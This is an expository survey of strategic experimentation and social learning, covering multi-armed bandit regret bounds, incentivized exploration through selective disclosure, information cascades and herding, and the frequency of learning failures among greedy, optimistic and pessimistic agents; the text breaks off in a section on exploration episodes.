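# Strategic experimentation and social learning: how agents who both produce and use information explore, exploit and share

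## The problem: agents who produce and consume information

Strategic experimentation and social learning are related areas of economic theory that computer scientists now study too. Both concern decision-makers who face the same uncertain options and can learn from one another's experience. Social learning research is mostly about what people infer from those who chose before them. In strategic experimentation, researchers study how much each member of a group will experiment when the others will see the results.

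Restaurant reviews are the usual example of people both consuming and producing information. A diner reads earlier reviews, picks a restaurant, eats there and perhaps adds a review for later diners. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this a dual role and also finds it in the choice of films, hotels and home appliances and, at higher stakes, in the choice of a doctor or a drug. People can also produce information without writing anything. When drivers follow the navigation app Waze, their phones send it GPS signals, and Waze uses these signals to estimate delays for later drivers.

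A diner who tries an unknown restaurant risks a wasted evening, but if the food is good, everyone who reads the review gains. Economists call the effect of one person's choice on what others know an information externality. Self-interested people don't take it into account, so they tend to try too few new things. A restaurant with two lukewarm early reviews may stay empty for years even if it is the best in town.

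### What a lone learner can achieve

Theorists model such choices as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. The original motivation was medical, to learn from a trial while harming as few of its patients as possible.

An agent is a decision-maker, human or program, who chooses among options, called arms, and cares about its own reward. Choosing arm a gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1. The agent does not know the arm's average reward, μ_a, at the start, and it never sees what the other arms would have given. The agent's beliefs about these averages, expressed as probabilities, are called its prior before it sees any results and its posterior afterwards. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means choosing an arm for the information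 it yields, even though another looks better.

Regret measures how well a sequence of choices does. Over T rounds with rewards r_1 to r_T it is

R(T) = T · max μ_a − E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

the expected reward lost compared with choosing the best arm every time. Bayesian regret averages this quantity over the prior. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner loses a fixed amount per round for ever. If it grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

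Suppose one decision-maker makes all T choices between two arms with noisy rewards. Slivkins gives a short argument that bounds the loss from choosing the worse arm. After n trials of an arm, its true average lies within √(2 log T / n) of the observed one, with a probability of error too small to matter to the total. The decision-maker alternates between the arms until these ranges for the two arms no longer overlap, then keeps the better arm. Let Δ be the gap between the true averages. The ranges can overlap only while Δ ≤ 4√(2 log T / n), so n is at most 32 log T / Δ² during this phase. Each trial of the worse arm loses Δ on average, so the total loss is at most about 32 log T / Δ.

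For a fixed gap Δ, regret is of order log T. This bound divides by Δ, so it is useless when the gap is tiny. But each mistake then loses only Δ, so total regret over T rounds is at most ΔT. The two bounds are equal when Δ is of order √(log T / T), which gives a worst-case regret of order √(T log T). Refined algorithms remove the logarithm, leaving √T.

Three standard algorithms reach these rates, up to logarithmic factors in the worst case. Successive elimination plays all surviving arms in turn and drops an arm once its range lies wholly below another's. UCB ("upper confidence bound") plays the arm whose range has the highest upper end, which favours arms that have given high rewards or been tried few times. Thompson sampling draws one set of averages at random from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest average in that draw. All three adapt to results as they come in. A learner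 who explores on a schedule set in advance does worse, with regret of order T^(2/3).

No algorithm can do much better than log T and √T. Any test that tells a fair coin from one that succeeds with probability (1 + ε)/2 with 99% accuracy needs more than 1/(4ε²) flips. Two arms with a gap of about 1/√T can therefore remain hard to tell apart for all T rounds. The learner then picks the worse arm in a good share of the rounds, losing about 1/√T each time and order √T in total. For K arms, *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives a worst-case lower bound of √(KT)/20 on the total loss.

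In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the matching result for a fixed gap, which is that regret must grow at least logarithmically with T. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states the result, each inferior arm needs about log(T)/KL trials, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data distinguish that arm's rewards from the best arm's. The theorem has to be limited to algorithms that do tolerably well on every problem, because a learner who always plays arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best.

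Over a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, so either rate is very small per round. But log T never stops growing, so a learner who performs well must keep returning to arms that look worse, at longer and longer intervals, for as long as the process runs. A lone learner has a reason to do this, because whoever explores early also collects the later rewards. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) starts its account of the problem from this point. If T different people make one choice each, none of them has this reason to explore.

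### Exploration, exploitation and incentives

*Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-way trade-off between exploration, exploitation and agents' incentives. Society wants exploration because later agents can use what it reveals, and exploitation because information is worth nothing until somebody acts on it. The agents' incentives favour only exploitation, because each would rather somebody else explored. A planner who chose for everybody would face only the ordinary bandit problem, but asking agents to explore achieves little when they choose for themselves.

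An agent who maximises only the reward of its present choice is myopic. Being myopic is in the self-interest of an agent who will act only once.

The trade-off creates a role for a principal, meaning a planner or platform that sees past results and can inform, advise or pay agents but cannot command them. Mansour and colleagues rule out payment, so their principal can only control what later agents learn about earlier agents' results. This can be enough to influence agents' choices because each agent picks the arm with the highest average reward under its posterior, which depends on what the agent has seen. The principal can therefore change which arm looks best by choosing what to show agents, even though it cannot change the arms' rewards or the agents' preferences.

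If the principal shares nothing, every agent takes the arm that the prior favours. If it shares everything, every agent exploits the full record, so together the agents carry out the greedy algorithm, which always exploits. Neither policy produces deliberate exploration, which therefore requires partial disclosure.

The principal's interests may differ from those of the agents. Slivkins assumes that a company's aims in getting its users to explore are typically close to the users' joint interest. This seems more plausible for a navigation app than for a shop that earns more on some products than on others.

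### What full disclosure costs in a small example

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) uses an example small enough to work by hand. Arm 1's reward is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the arm pays that amount every time. Arm 2 either always pays 1, with probability 0.4, or always pays 0. Everyone knows these odds, but no one knows the outcomes. Because there is no noise, one trial of an arm reveals its reward exactly, which removes the statistical difficulty and leaves only the incentive problem.

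Suppose agents arrive one at a time, each chooses once, and every result is public. The first agent takes arm 1, because its average reward is 0.5 and arm 2's is 0.4. This reveals arm 1's reward, r, but the second agent still expects 0.4 from arm 2. If r is above 0.4, which has probability 0.6, the second agent also takes arm 1. Every later agent has the same information and makes the same choice, so nobody ever tries arm 2. If r is below 0.4, the second agent tries arm 2, and every later agent knows both rewards and takes the larger.

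| Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Probability | Agents settle on | Agents' average reward | Planner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | 1 | 0.24 | arm 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| above 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | arm 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| below 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 | arm 2 | 1 | 1 |
| below 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | arm 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the rows are weighted by their probabilities, the agents average 0.628 a round in the long run, compared with 0.700 for a planner who finds the better arm. The 0.072 difference comes entirely from the top row, where the agents lose an average of 0.3 a round without ever finding out. This is a learning failure, meaning that agents never try the best arm or abandon it after a few trials. Because the failure persists, Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching about 72 after 1,000.

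The planner can reach 0.700 by sending the first agent to arm 2. If the reward is 1, no arm can do better, so all later agents also choose arm 2. If it is 0, arm 1 must be at least as good, and they choose arm 1 instead. Total Bayesian regret is only 0.3, all of it in the first round, however long the process runs.

This lowers the first agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.4. The second agent's expected reward rises by 0.12, from 0.58 under full disclosure to 0.70, and every later agent gains 0.072. These gains are the information externality, and the first agent has no reason to count them. One person making the same choice just twice would count them and start with arm 2, for an expected total of 1.10 rather than 1.08.

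Leaving an arm untried can still be the right choice. Once arm 1 has yielded some reward r above 0.4, trying arm 2 lowers the current agent's expected reward by r − 0.4 and raises each later agent's by 0.4(1 − r). If r = 0.5, the gain to a single later agent is enough to offset the loss. If r = 0.9, it takes 13 later agents, so a planner with fewer still to come would be right to leave arm 2 untried.

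Full disclosure stops exploration here because the second agent knows r exactly. An agent who received only a recommendation to take arm 2 could not tell whether arm 1 had yielded 0.1 or 0.7, and might sensibly comply. Chakarov and colleagues construct a scheme of this kind that gets agents to try both arms within three rounds.

The same failure occurs with other numbers. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, makes the argument for any two independent fixed rewards and proves a version for noisy rewards. In the fixed case, agents never try arm 2 if arm 1's reward exceeds the prior mean of arm 2. But the example depends on all agents having the same correct prior. An agent who was unjustifiably optimistic about arm 2 would try it and probably get a smaller reward, but later agents would be better informed.

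### Three questions that separate the models

Agents who choose repeatedly can use what their own choices reveal, unlike agents who act only once. They will therefore give up some immediate reward to learn, but they also have a reason to wait and let others experiment. Mansour and colleagues reserve the term "strategic experimentation" for models with such long-lived agents and no principal to coordinate them.

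In the example, each agent sees both the choices and the rewards of the others. If it saw only the choices, the second agent would learn nothing from watching the first take arm 1, because that choice was predictable from the prior. It would take arm 1 too, even if the first agent had received a reward of 0.05, and so would every later agent. The long-run average would fall from 0.628 to 0.5. The analysis is more complicated when agents also hold private information, because a choice can then reveal something about what the chooser knew.

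The problem depends on whether anyone can control what agents see. If nobody can, the task is to work out how much agents learn from self-interest alone. If a principal can, the task is to design what agents see, and much depends on how complete the control is. Chakarov and colleagues give the example of a driver who hears a traffic report on the radio and ignores a navigation app's suggestion to try another road. The app still has information that the driver lacks, but it can no longer predict which advice the driver will take, because the driver now has information from outside the app.

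## Herding: agents who see others' choices but not their results

Agents who see only one another's choices can still learn from those choices if each agent also has some private information. A diner who passes a full restaurant and an empty one may reasonably infer that some of the people in the full one had a reason to pick it. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which this reasoning can lead rational agents who all want the same thing to copy one another into the worse choice and stay there.

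### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, work through the simplest version. Two restaurants, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one. Agents arrive one at a time and choose once. Before choosing, each agent receives a private signal, such as a friend's tip, which is correct with probability p > 1/2. Signals are independent, given which restaurant is better. Each agent sees all earlier choices, but not the earlier signals or how the meals turned out. An agent who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a fair coin.

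The first agent follows its signal, so its choice reveals the signal to everyone. Suppose it chooses A. The second agent also chooses A if its own signal favours A. If its signal favours B, the two signals cancel and it tosses a coin.

Now suppose that both have chosen A and that p is 0.7. This happens with probability 0.595 if A is better and 0.195 if B is better. The third agent therefore gives A a 75% chance of being better before it consults its own signal. A signal for B would lower this only to 57%, so the third agent chooses A whatever its signal.

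This is an information cascade, a situation in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private signal. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, because it knows the third would have chosen A whatever its signal. The fourth and every later agent therefore face the same decision as the third, so a queue of a thousand people outside A is no better evidence than the first two customers were.

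If the first two agents choose differently, the third can infer that their signals were opposite. The two signals cancel, and the process starts again with the third agent.

### The chance of ending in the right cascade

Because of these restarts, the calculation can take agents in pairs. Suppose A is better. Both members of a pair choose A if the first has a correct signal and the second either has one too or wins the coin toss, which has probability p(p + (1 − p)/2) = p(1 + p)/2. By the same reasoning, both choose B with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. They split with probability p(1 − p), and then the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the first pair to agree is right is therefore

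P(correct cascade) = [p(1 + p)/2] / [1 − p(1 − p)] = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

For p = 0.7 this is 0.595/0.79, or about 75%. Cascades also start quickly. The first agreeing pair is complete after about 2.5 agents on average, and the chance that ten agents choose without forming one is about 1 in 2,400.

An agent who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching others' choices adds only five percentage points. A majority vote among three signals would be right 78% of the time, and among 25 signals about 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that agents who see only choices always get less than half of the improvement that shared signals would eventually bring, and about 18% of it at p = 0.7.

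The planner's problem here is much easier than in the earlier example, where nobody could know arm 2's reward until somebody tried it. Here agents receive their signals whatever they choose, so a planner who could collect and publish the signals would not need anyone to explore by eating at the restaurant that looks worse.

Even without a planner, small changes in behaviour would help. If every agent with balanced evidence followed its own signal instead of tossing a coin, both choices in each pair would reveal a signal, and the chance of a correct cascade would rise to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84% for p = 0.7. These agents would lose nothing, but only later agents would gain, which makes this an information externality. Overconfident agents provide some of this benefit unintentionally, because they trust their own signals too much to toss the coin.

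Better information can also make a population less accurate. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The second agent and everyone after it follow the first, even when their own signals disagree with the first agent's. The whole population therefore acts on one signal and is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted from most junior to most senior so that the junior judges could not follow the senior ones.

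Cascades are easy to break because little evidence supports them. In the example with p = 0.7, one public tip for B, only as reliable as a private signal, lowers the chance that A is better from 75% to 57%. The next agent then follows its own signal. A long-standing fashion may therefore collapse after a small piece of news, which would be hard to explain if people conformed to avoid punishment for being different.

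The model depends on choices being coarse. If each agent could pick any point on a scale, and picked a different point for each belief, its choice would reveal its belief exactly and no cascade could form. Adding only a few options may not prevent a cascade. Suppose agents choose a number between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the loss is the square of the error. With p = 0.7 and only 0 and 1 available, the first agent follows its signal. If 1/2 is also available, the first agent chooses it whatever its signal, because the expected loss is 0.25 rather than 0.30, and everyone after it does the same.

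Banerjee's model has cascades even though its agents can choose any point between 0 and 1. Only one point has a positive payoff, so an agent who thinks a predecessor may have found it has no reason to choose a point close to it. The agent either copies the predecessor exactly or chooses a point elsewhere.

### Bounded and unbounded signals

With two possible signals of equal strength, no agent ever has overwhelming private evidence. The effect of this is easier to see if we measure evidence in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possibilities. Let R be the log odds in favour of A given all earlier choices, and let r be the amount that an agent's own signal adds. The agent chooses A if R + r is positive. In the example, a single signal changes the log odds by 0.85 in either direction and two choices of A raise them by 1.12, so the next agent chooses A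 even with a signal for B.

Signals are bounded if r lies between limits −M and M. Once R passes M, no signal can reverse the choice, so R stops moving and the public evidence never becomes conclusive. Signals are unbounded if arbitrarily strong ones can occur in both directions, however rarely. In that case R cannot settle at any finite value. If it did, each later agent would still have some fixed chance of receiving a signal strong enough to make them choose against the public evidence. Their choices would therefore remain informative, and an endless series of them would eventually push R past any limit.

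Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved the general result that agents can settle on the wrong choice if and only if private signals have bounded strength. Two similar-looking examples from Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate the difference. Let the signal be a number s between 0 and 1. If its density is 1/2 + s when A is better and 3/2 − s when B is, even the strongest signal for A favours it by only three to one, and learning can fail. If the densities are instead 2s and 2 − 2s, a signal of 0.999 favours A by 999 to one, and learning always succeeds eventually.

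Smith and Sørensen also distinguished herds from cascades. In a herd, all agents from some point on make the same choice, though stronger signals might have led some to choose differently. With bounded signals that vary continuously, a herd can form on the wrong choice without a cascade ever starting. Each choice reveals a little information, but the amount shrinks so fast that later agents never learn enough to correct the mistake.

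In the published version of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) let agents have different preferences and found an outcome they call confounded learning. Agents of each type keep splitting between the two choices forever, but the history no longer helps anyone tell which situation they are in. An observer who doesn't know each agent's preferences may see the same mixture of choices in either situation.

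In practice, no one can establish whether signals are bounded, because no data set could distinguish very rare decisive signals from none. How long learning takes therefore matters at least as much as whether it eventually succeeds. In the 1996 version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen concluded that when a correct herd is certain to form and no signal is conclusive, the average time until the herd starts is infinite. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, later work by Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2018) found that this average can be finite or infinite, depending on how often very strong signals occur.

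### How fast agents learn when they act repeatedly

Friends, rival firms and professional forecasters watch one another for years and keep receiving new private information. Economists model this with a fixed group of agents who each receive a new signal and make a new choice in every period. The signals do not depend on what the agents choose, so they still have no reason to explore. Each agent could eventually find the right answer alone, and the question is how much faster it learns by watching the others.

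The standard measure is the rate r at which mistakes become less likely. When the number of periods t is large, the probability that an agent chooses wrongly is roughly e^(−rt). If a lone agent has rate r_a, n agents who share all their signals have rate n·r_a, because each sees n signals per period.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) proved that when agents see only choices, the rate stays below a constant that does not depend on n. It assumed myopic agents who all observe one another. The proof estimates the probability that the whole group has been unanimously wrong from the start. An agent breaks with such a consensus only if its private evidence passes a threshold, which rises as the consensus lasts. If the threshold were very high, almost nobody would dissent anyway, so the others' conformity would mean little and an agent would need less evidence to dissent.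 If it were very low, continued conformity would be strong evidence for the consensus, and the agent would need more. The threshold settles where these effects balance.

For signals with a Normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability that all n agents are wrong decays at a rate of 4n/(√n + 1)² times r_a. No agent can learn faster than this, because each agent is at least as likely to be wrong as all of them are at once. The table gives learning speeds as multiples of a lone agent's.

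| Agents | Speed if they share signals | Upper limit if they see only choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.9 |

The limit never exceeds 4, so in the long run four agents who share signals do better than any number who see only one another's choices. Harel and colleagues also found that when a wrong consensus has lasted a long time, every member's private signals almost certainly favour the right choice. Each agent sets its own evidence aside because the others seem sure, even though they are doing the same.

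Group size does help at the start. If each agent's signals keep the same quality as the group grows, the first round of choices works like a large poll, and almost everyone is right from the second period on. After that, the rate of progress hardly improves with group size. To separate the two effects, Harel and colleagues made each signal weaker as the group grew, so that the group's total information per period stayed the same. For any given number of periods, everyone in a large enough group then follows the first-round majority throughout, and is right at most 84% of the time. If the agents pooled their signals, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time after ten periods.

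*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) shows that patience does not remove the limit on how fast agents learn, even though patient agents could make a poor choice now to draw more information out of others later. The result holds for any degree of patience short of complete indifference to delay, and for any network in which information can travel from each agent to every other. An agent can always copy a neighbour, so in equilibrium all agents learn at the same rate. If that rate were very high, neighbours' choices would soon be far better evidence than an agent's own signals. Agents would then ignore their own signals, so their choices would reveal nothing new and learning could not stay that fast.

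If signals are right 90% of the time, this argument shows that 1,000 agents learn no faster than ten who share signals, so at least 99% of the private information is wasted. The limit also seems to apply early. Huang and colleagues calculated how myopic agents in a line, each watching the neighbour on either side, would do over the first ten periods. In every period, the agents did worse than a group of five who shared their signals.

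Both results leave open whether self-interest is the cause. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, addressed this by letting a planner dictate how every agent responds to what it sees. Even then, the slowest learner cannot exceed a fixed rate. When signals are right with probability p, the limit is (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.75 this is 0.549, compared with 0.144 for a lone agent, so four agents sharing signals would learn faster than this limit. The same formula lowers the figure of ten agents in Huang and colleagues' example to four.

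Each choice should be correct, but it should also reveal the agent's signals to the others, and these aims conflict. To be right nearly always, an agent must go along with a unanimous group even when its own signals disagree. But if all agents do that, a group that starts out wrong may never correct itself. The planner can avoid the conflict for some agents by letting others do worse. If half of the agents always follow their latest signal, their choices never become more accurate, but the other half can infer those signals from their choices and learn at a rate that grows with the size of the group.

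A planner who wants everybody to learn can still come close to the limit with a large enough group and independent signals. When everyone sees everyone, the planner would have each agent follow its own past signals while they are decisive and otherwise follow the previous period's majority. Self-interested agents would deviate from this rule, because each would do better by always following the majority. The limit disappears if each situation has two equally good choices, because an agent can then reveal its signal by which one it picks, without lowering its payoff.

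### Waiting for others to choose first

So far the model has fixed when each agent acts. If agents can instead choose when to act, they can wait to see what others choose, and then they may stop producing information for one another.

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) studied firms that may each receive an opportunity to invest. More firms receive one when conditions are good, so a firm with an opportunity has private evidence that conditions are good. Investing is irreversible and visible to all. Waiting costs money, but it lets a firm see how many others invest.

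In equilibrium, the firms cannot all invest immediately. If they did, any one of them would gain by waiting a period and inferring from the number that invested how good conditions were. Nor can they all plan to wait one period and then invest, because they would learn nothing by waiting and might as well invest now. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm therefore invests with a probability at which the expected value of what it would learn by waiting equals the loss from delay.

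This balance determines how much information can come out in each period. In the working-paper version, Gale and Chamley (1992) state that once there are enough firms, the rate of investment no longer depends on their number, and additional firms only increase the number waiting. A quiet spell ends in either a surge of investment or a collapse. In a collapse, firms see that few others have invested, take this as bad news and stop investing, even though many of them hold opportunities and conditions may be good. When firms can react to one another very quickly, the game ends almost at once, and such a collapse has a positive probability.

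Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Zhang (1997) in which agents can delay acting, and each knows how reliable its own signal is but not how reliable the others' are. The best-informed agent has the least to gain from waiting, so it moves first, after a long period in which nobody acts. Everyone else then follows immediately, so all of them act on a single agent's signal.

### Cascades in the laboratory

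Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the sequential model with urns. In their basic design, two urns held the same two kinds of ball, but a different kind made up two thirds of each urn. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six people took turns looking privately at one ball drawn from it and announcing a guess about which urn it was. They heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier balls, and they earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to outweigh a later subject's own draw, cascades usually formed.

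This does not prove that the subjects reasoned as the theory assumes. If everyone follows Bayes' rule and goes with their own draw when the evidence is balanced, the rational guess differs from the subject's own draw only about once on average in a run of six guesses with these urns. A subject who ignored the others and always followed their own draw would therefore still make the rational guess about 82% of the time. Only the remaining guesses can distinguish this behavior from the reasoning the theory assumes.

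Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether Bayesian reasoning was behind the cascades. They found little support for it. The simple rule of following one's own signal explained their data much better.

Another difficulty is that a subject who agrees with the majority may have had a signal that favored the same choice. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed this by eliciting subjects' beliefs as well as their choices, and by using continuous signals instead of binary ones. The analysis also allowed for subjects who expect earlier players to have made mistakes, which would be a good reason to give the majority less weight than the theory prescribes.

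People sometimes follow others into error. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) in which financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals. But if many people rely on their own signals more than Bayes' rule recommends, as Huck and Oechssler's results suggest, their choices keep revealing information after a cascade should have started. These people make more mistakes, but those who choose later can learn more from their choices.

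## Learning failures when everyone sees all results and no one explores

Agents in a cascade go wrong because they see what others chose but not how it turned out. Online reviews largely fix this by letting customers read about earlier customers' experiences, but reviews exist only for products that somebody has bought. In the earlier example with two fixed rewards, one decent result from arm 1 kept every later agent away from arm 2, even though all results were public. The same failure occurs with other priors and with noisy rewards, and a short proof gives a lower bound on its probability.

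*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies learning failures in a simple model. Agents arrive one at a time, see every earlier choice and reward, and choose once between two arms. They have the same tastes and no private information.

### Why greedy agents may never try the second arm

Suppose the agents share a prior under which arm 1 has the higher expected average, so E[μ_1] > E[μ_2]. Together, they carry out the greedy algorithm. Banihashem and colleagues prove that

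P(nobody ever tries arm 2) ≥ E[μ_1] − E[μ_2].

The proof, which they credit to Mark Sellke, follows the advantage that agent t expects arm 1 to have:

Z_t = E[μ_1 − μ_2 | all results before round t].

Agent t chooses arm 2 only if Z_t is zero or negative. New results can move Z_t in either direction, but on average they leave it unchanged, because an agent who expected the next result to raise the estimate would already have raised it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. By the optional stopping theorem, its average stays the same even if we decide when to stop based on the results so far, provided there is a deadline. This is why a gambler cannot make money on average in a fair game by choosing when to leave.

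Now stop when an agent first chooses arm 2, or after round T if nobody does, and let Z_τ be the value at that moment. Then

E[μ_1] − E[μ_2] = E[Z_τ] = P(tried) · E[Z_τ | tried] + P(never tried) · E[Z_τ | never tried].

If an agent is choosing arm 2, Z_τ is at most 0. If nobody has chosen it, Z_τ is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most P(never tried), which proves the result. The bound does not depend on the number of agents, so a larger population does not help. The proof also allows any amount of noise and any correlation between the arms.

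The true probability of failure can be much higher than the bound. In the earlier example, the prior means were 0.5 and 0.4, so the bound was 0.1, but the probability that agents never tried arm 2 was 0.6. The bound was loose because Z_τ was usually far from its limits of 0 and 1. It averaged −0.2 when agents tried arm 2 and 0.3 when they did not, so its overall mean was 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1, as the theorem requires.

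With more than two arms, the same proof shows that everyone stays with arm 1 with probability at least E[μ_1] minus the expected average of the best other arm. When there are many other arms, this difference is often negative, so the bound is useless.

### When the failure is costly

Ignoring arm 2 causes no regret if arm 1 is better. To show that Bayesian regret grows in proportion to T, we also need arm 2 to be better by a fixed margin in some of the cases where nobody tries it.

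Let D = E[μ_1] − E[μ_2], and suppose that the arms' averages are independent under the prior. Pick a margin α small enough that μ_1 is at least 1 − 2α with probability no more than D/2. Nobody tries arm 2 with probability at least D, so with probability at least D/2 nobody tries it and μ_1 is also below 1 − 2α. Whether anyone tries arm 2 depends only on the results from arm 1, which carry no information about μ_2. In these cases μ_2 therefore still exceeds 1 − α as often as the prior implies. When it does, every round loses at least α, which gives

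Bayesian regret ≥ T · α · (D/2) · P(μ_2 > 1 − α).

A suitable α exists if the probability that μ_1 = 1 is less than D/2. The bound is then positive as long as arm 2 has some chance of exceeding 1 − α. This shows that the loss never stops, but the bound can be far below the actual loss. In the earlier example, α = 0.025 gives a loss of at least 0.0005 a round, while the actual loss was 0.072.

If the arms are correlated, a result from arm 1 also gives information about arm 2. The argument still works if μ_2 keeps some minimum chance of being near 1 whatever the value of μ_1. Banihashem and colleagues show that this condition holds whenever the prior density stays above some positive number for every pair of averages. The condition can fail when the arms are closely linked, and greedy choice succeeds in some of these cases.

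### Agents who act on rough estimates

Few diners calculate posteriors, so the failure would matter less if it depended on exact Bayesian reasoning. Banihashem and colleagues therefore also analyse agents who need only be roughly consistent with the data. In this analysis, each arm's average reward is a fixed number, rewards are 0 or 1, and everyone starts with N_0 results from each arm, which might come from journalists or paid reviewers.

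Each agent assigns each arm a score, called an index, and picks the arm with the higher index. If an arm has n results with average m, its index can be any number between m − √(η/n) and m + √(η/n), cut off at 0 and 1. The parameter η sets how far the index can be from the observed average. The true average lies in this range with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), so η of about 1.8 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval.

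Agents who satisfy this condition are called η-confident. They may be optimistic about one arm and pessimistic about the other, give recent results more weight, or choose partly at random, and agents may differ in their behavior. Bayesian agents whose mistaken priors are Beta distributions are also η-confident for some value of η.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability that η-confident agents never choose the better arm is at least e^(−Cη) times a factor that depends on the initial data, where C does not depend on the number of agents. This holds when both arms' averages are some distance from 0 and 1 and N_0 is large enough relative to η. With less initial data, a similar result holds, but agents may try the better arm a few times before abandoning it.

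The failure happens when two independent events coincide. The better arm's initial results are unusually poor, averaging below some number q_1, and the worse arm's running average never falls below a higher number q_2, which lies slightly under its true average. If q_2 exceeds q_1 by more than 2√(η/N_0), even the highest index allowed for the better arm is below the lowest index allowed for the worse arm. All agents then choose the worse arm, so they produce no new results that could correct the better arm's poor average.

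For this to happen, the better arm's initial average must be too low by a few times √(η/N_0). This required error and the typical error of an average of N_0 results both shrink in proportion to 1/√N_0, so collecting more initial results does not make the required error rarer. The probability of such an error depends mainly on η, as long as the gap Δ between the arms is no more than about 1/√N_0. The probability that the worse arm's running average stays above q_2 forever is of order √((1 + η)/N_0), which falls slowly as N_0 grows.

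If agents compare averages, η is 0 and the probability of failure is at least of order 1/√N_0 when the gap is this small. Earlier textbook examples relied on a much rarer event, in which every initial result from the better arm is 0. With 100 initial results and an arm that succeeds half the time, the probability of that event is about 1 in 10^30. For the same N_0, the new bound is 1/10, up to a constant factor. Regret is at least Δ times the failure probability times T, so it grows in proportion to T for any fixed η.

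### Why optimism helps and pessimism does not

An optimistic agent uses the upper end of the range as its index, which favours arms with few results. If all agents do this with the same η, Banihashem and colleagues show that for a fixed gap between the arms, regret is at most of order

T · e^(−cη) + η,

where c is another constant. Failure therefore becomes exponentially rarer as optimism increases, which nearly matches the lower bound for η-confident agents.

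The UCB algorithm is an extreme case of this behaviour. The confidence ranges given earlier for a lone learner, √(2 log T / n), correspond to η = 2 log T, or about 28 for a million rounds. With η this large, the term that grows with T nearly disappears and regret is of order log T. Agents who use ordinary 95% ranges are far less optimistic. Their η does not increase as the population grows, so some chance of permanent failure remains.

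Not everyone has to be optimistic. Suppose each agent is an optimist with probability q, independently of the others, and the rest are merely η-confident. Regret is then at most of order

T · e^(−cη) + η/q.

The optimists try the better arm often enough to narrow everyone's range for it, and after that even pessimists rarely have grounds to choose the worse arm. If only 1% of agents are optimists, this takes about 100 times as long as it would if all were, but the delay does not grow with T. The term proportional to T remains unless the optimists' η grows with log T. A few moderate optimists make permanent failure less likely but cannot rule it out. Like overconfident agents in a cascade, they benefit others by making choices that look mistaken.

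Pessimistic agents use the lower end of the range. This also moves their estimates away from the observed averages, but it tends to preserve a wrong consensus because it penalises arms with few results, such as the neglected arm. As agents keep choosing the popular arm, its range narrows and its index rises towards its average, while the neglected arm keeps its full penalty.

The proof for pessimists is easier because the better arm's early average only has to be slightly below the worse arm's, without the extra margin of 2√(η/N_0). The lower bound on the failure probability is therefore the same as for agents who compare averages, and greater pessimism does not reduce it. The bound still holds if agents differ in how pessimistic they are, provided that N_0 is large enough for the most pessimistic of them.

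Banihashem and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds for each behaviour. They gave the arms average rewards of 0.5 ± 0.05 or 0.5 ± 0.01. Failures were frequent. They were least common among optimistic agents, more common among those who used plain averages, and most common among pessimistic agents.

### Agents who make several choices each

People often make several related choices in a row, which gives them a selfish reason to explore. For example, someone who wants a picture from an AI tool may try a few prompts and keep the best result. Even if each person explores very little, one might hope that this exploration adds up over a large population.

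*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that they need not. In its model, each agent sees all earlier agents' results and then makes m choices in a row, called an episode. The agent plans its episode to maximize its own score, which may be the sum, maximum or minimum of its rewards, or any other function that does not depend on their order and never falls when a reward rises. Choosing an arm has a small selection cost, such as the time it takes to write a prompt, and agents may skip a choice.

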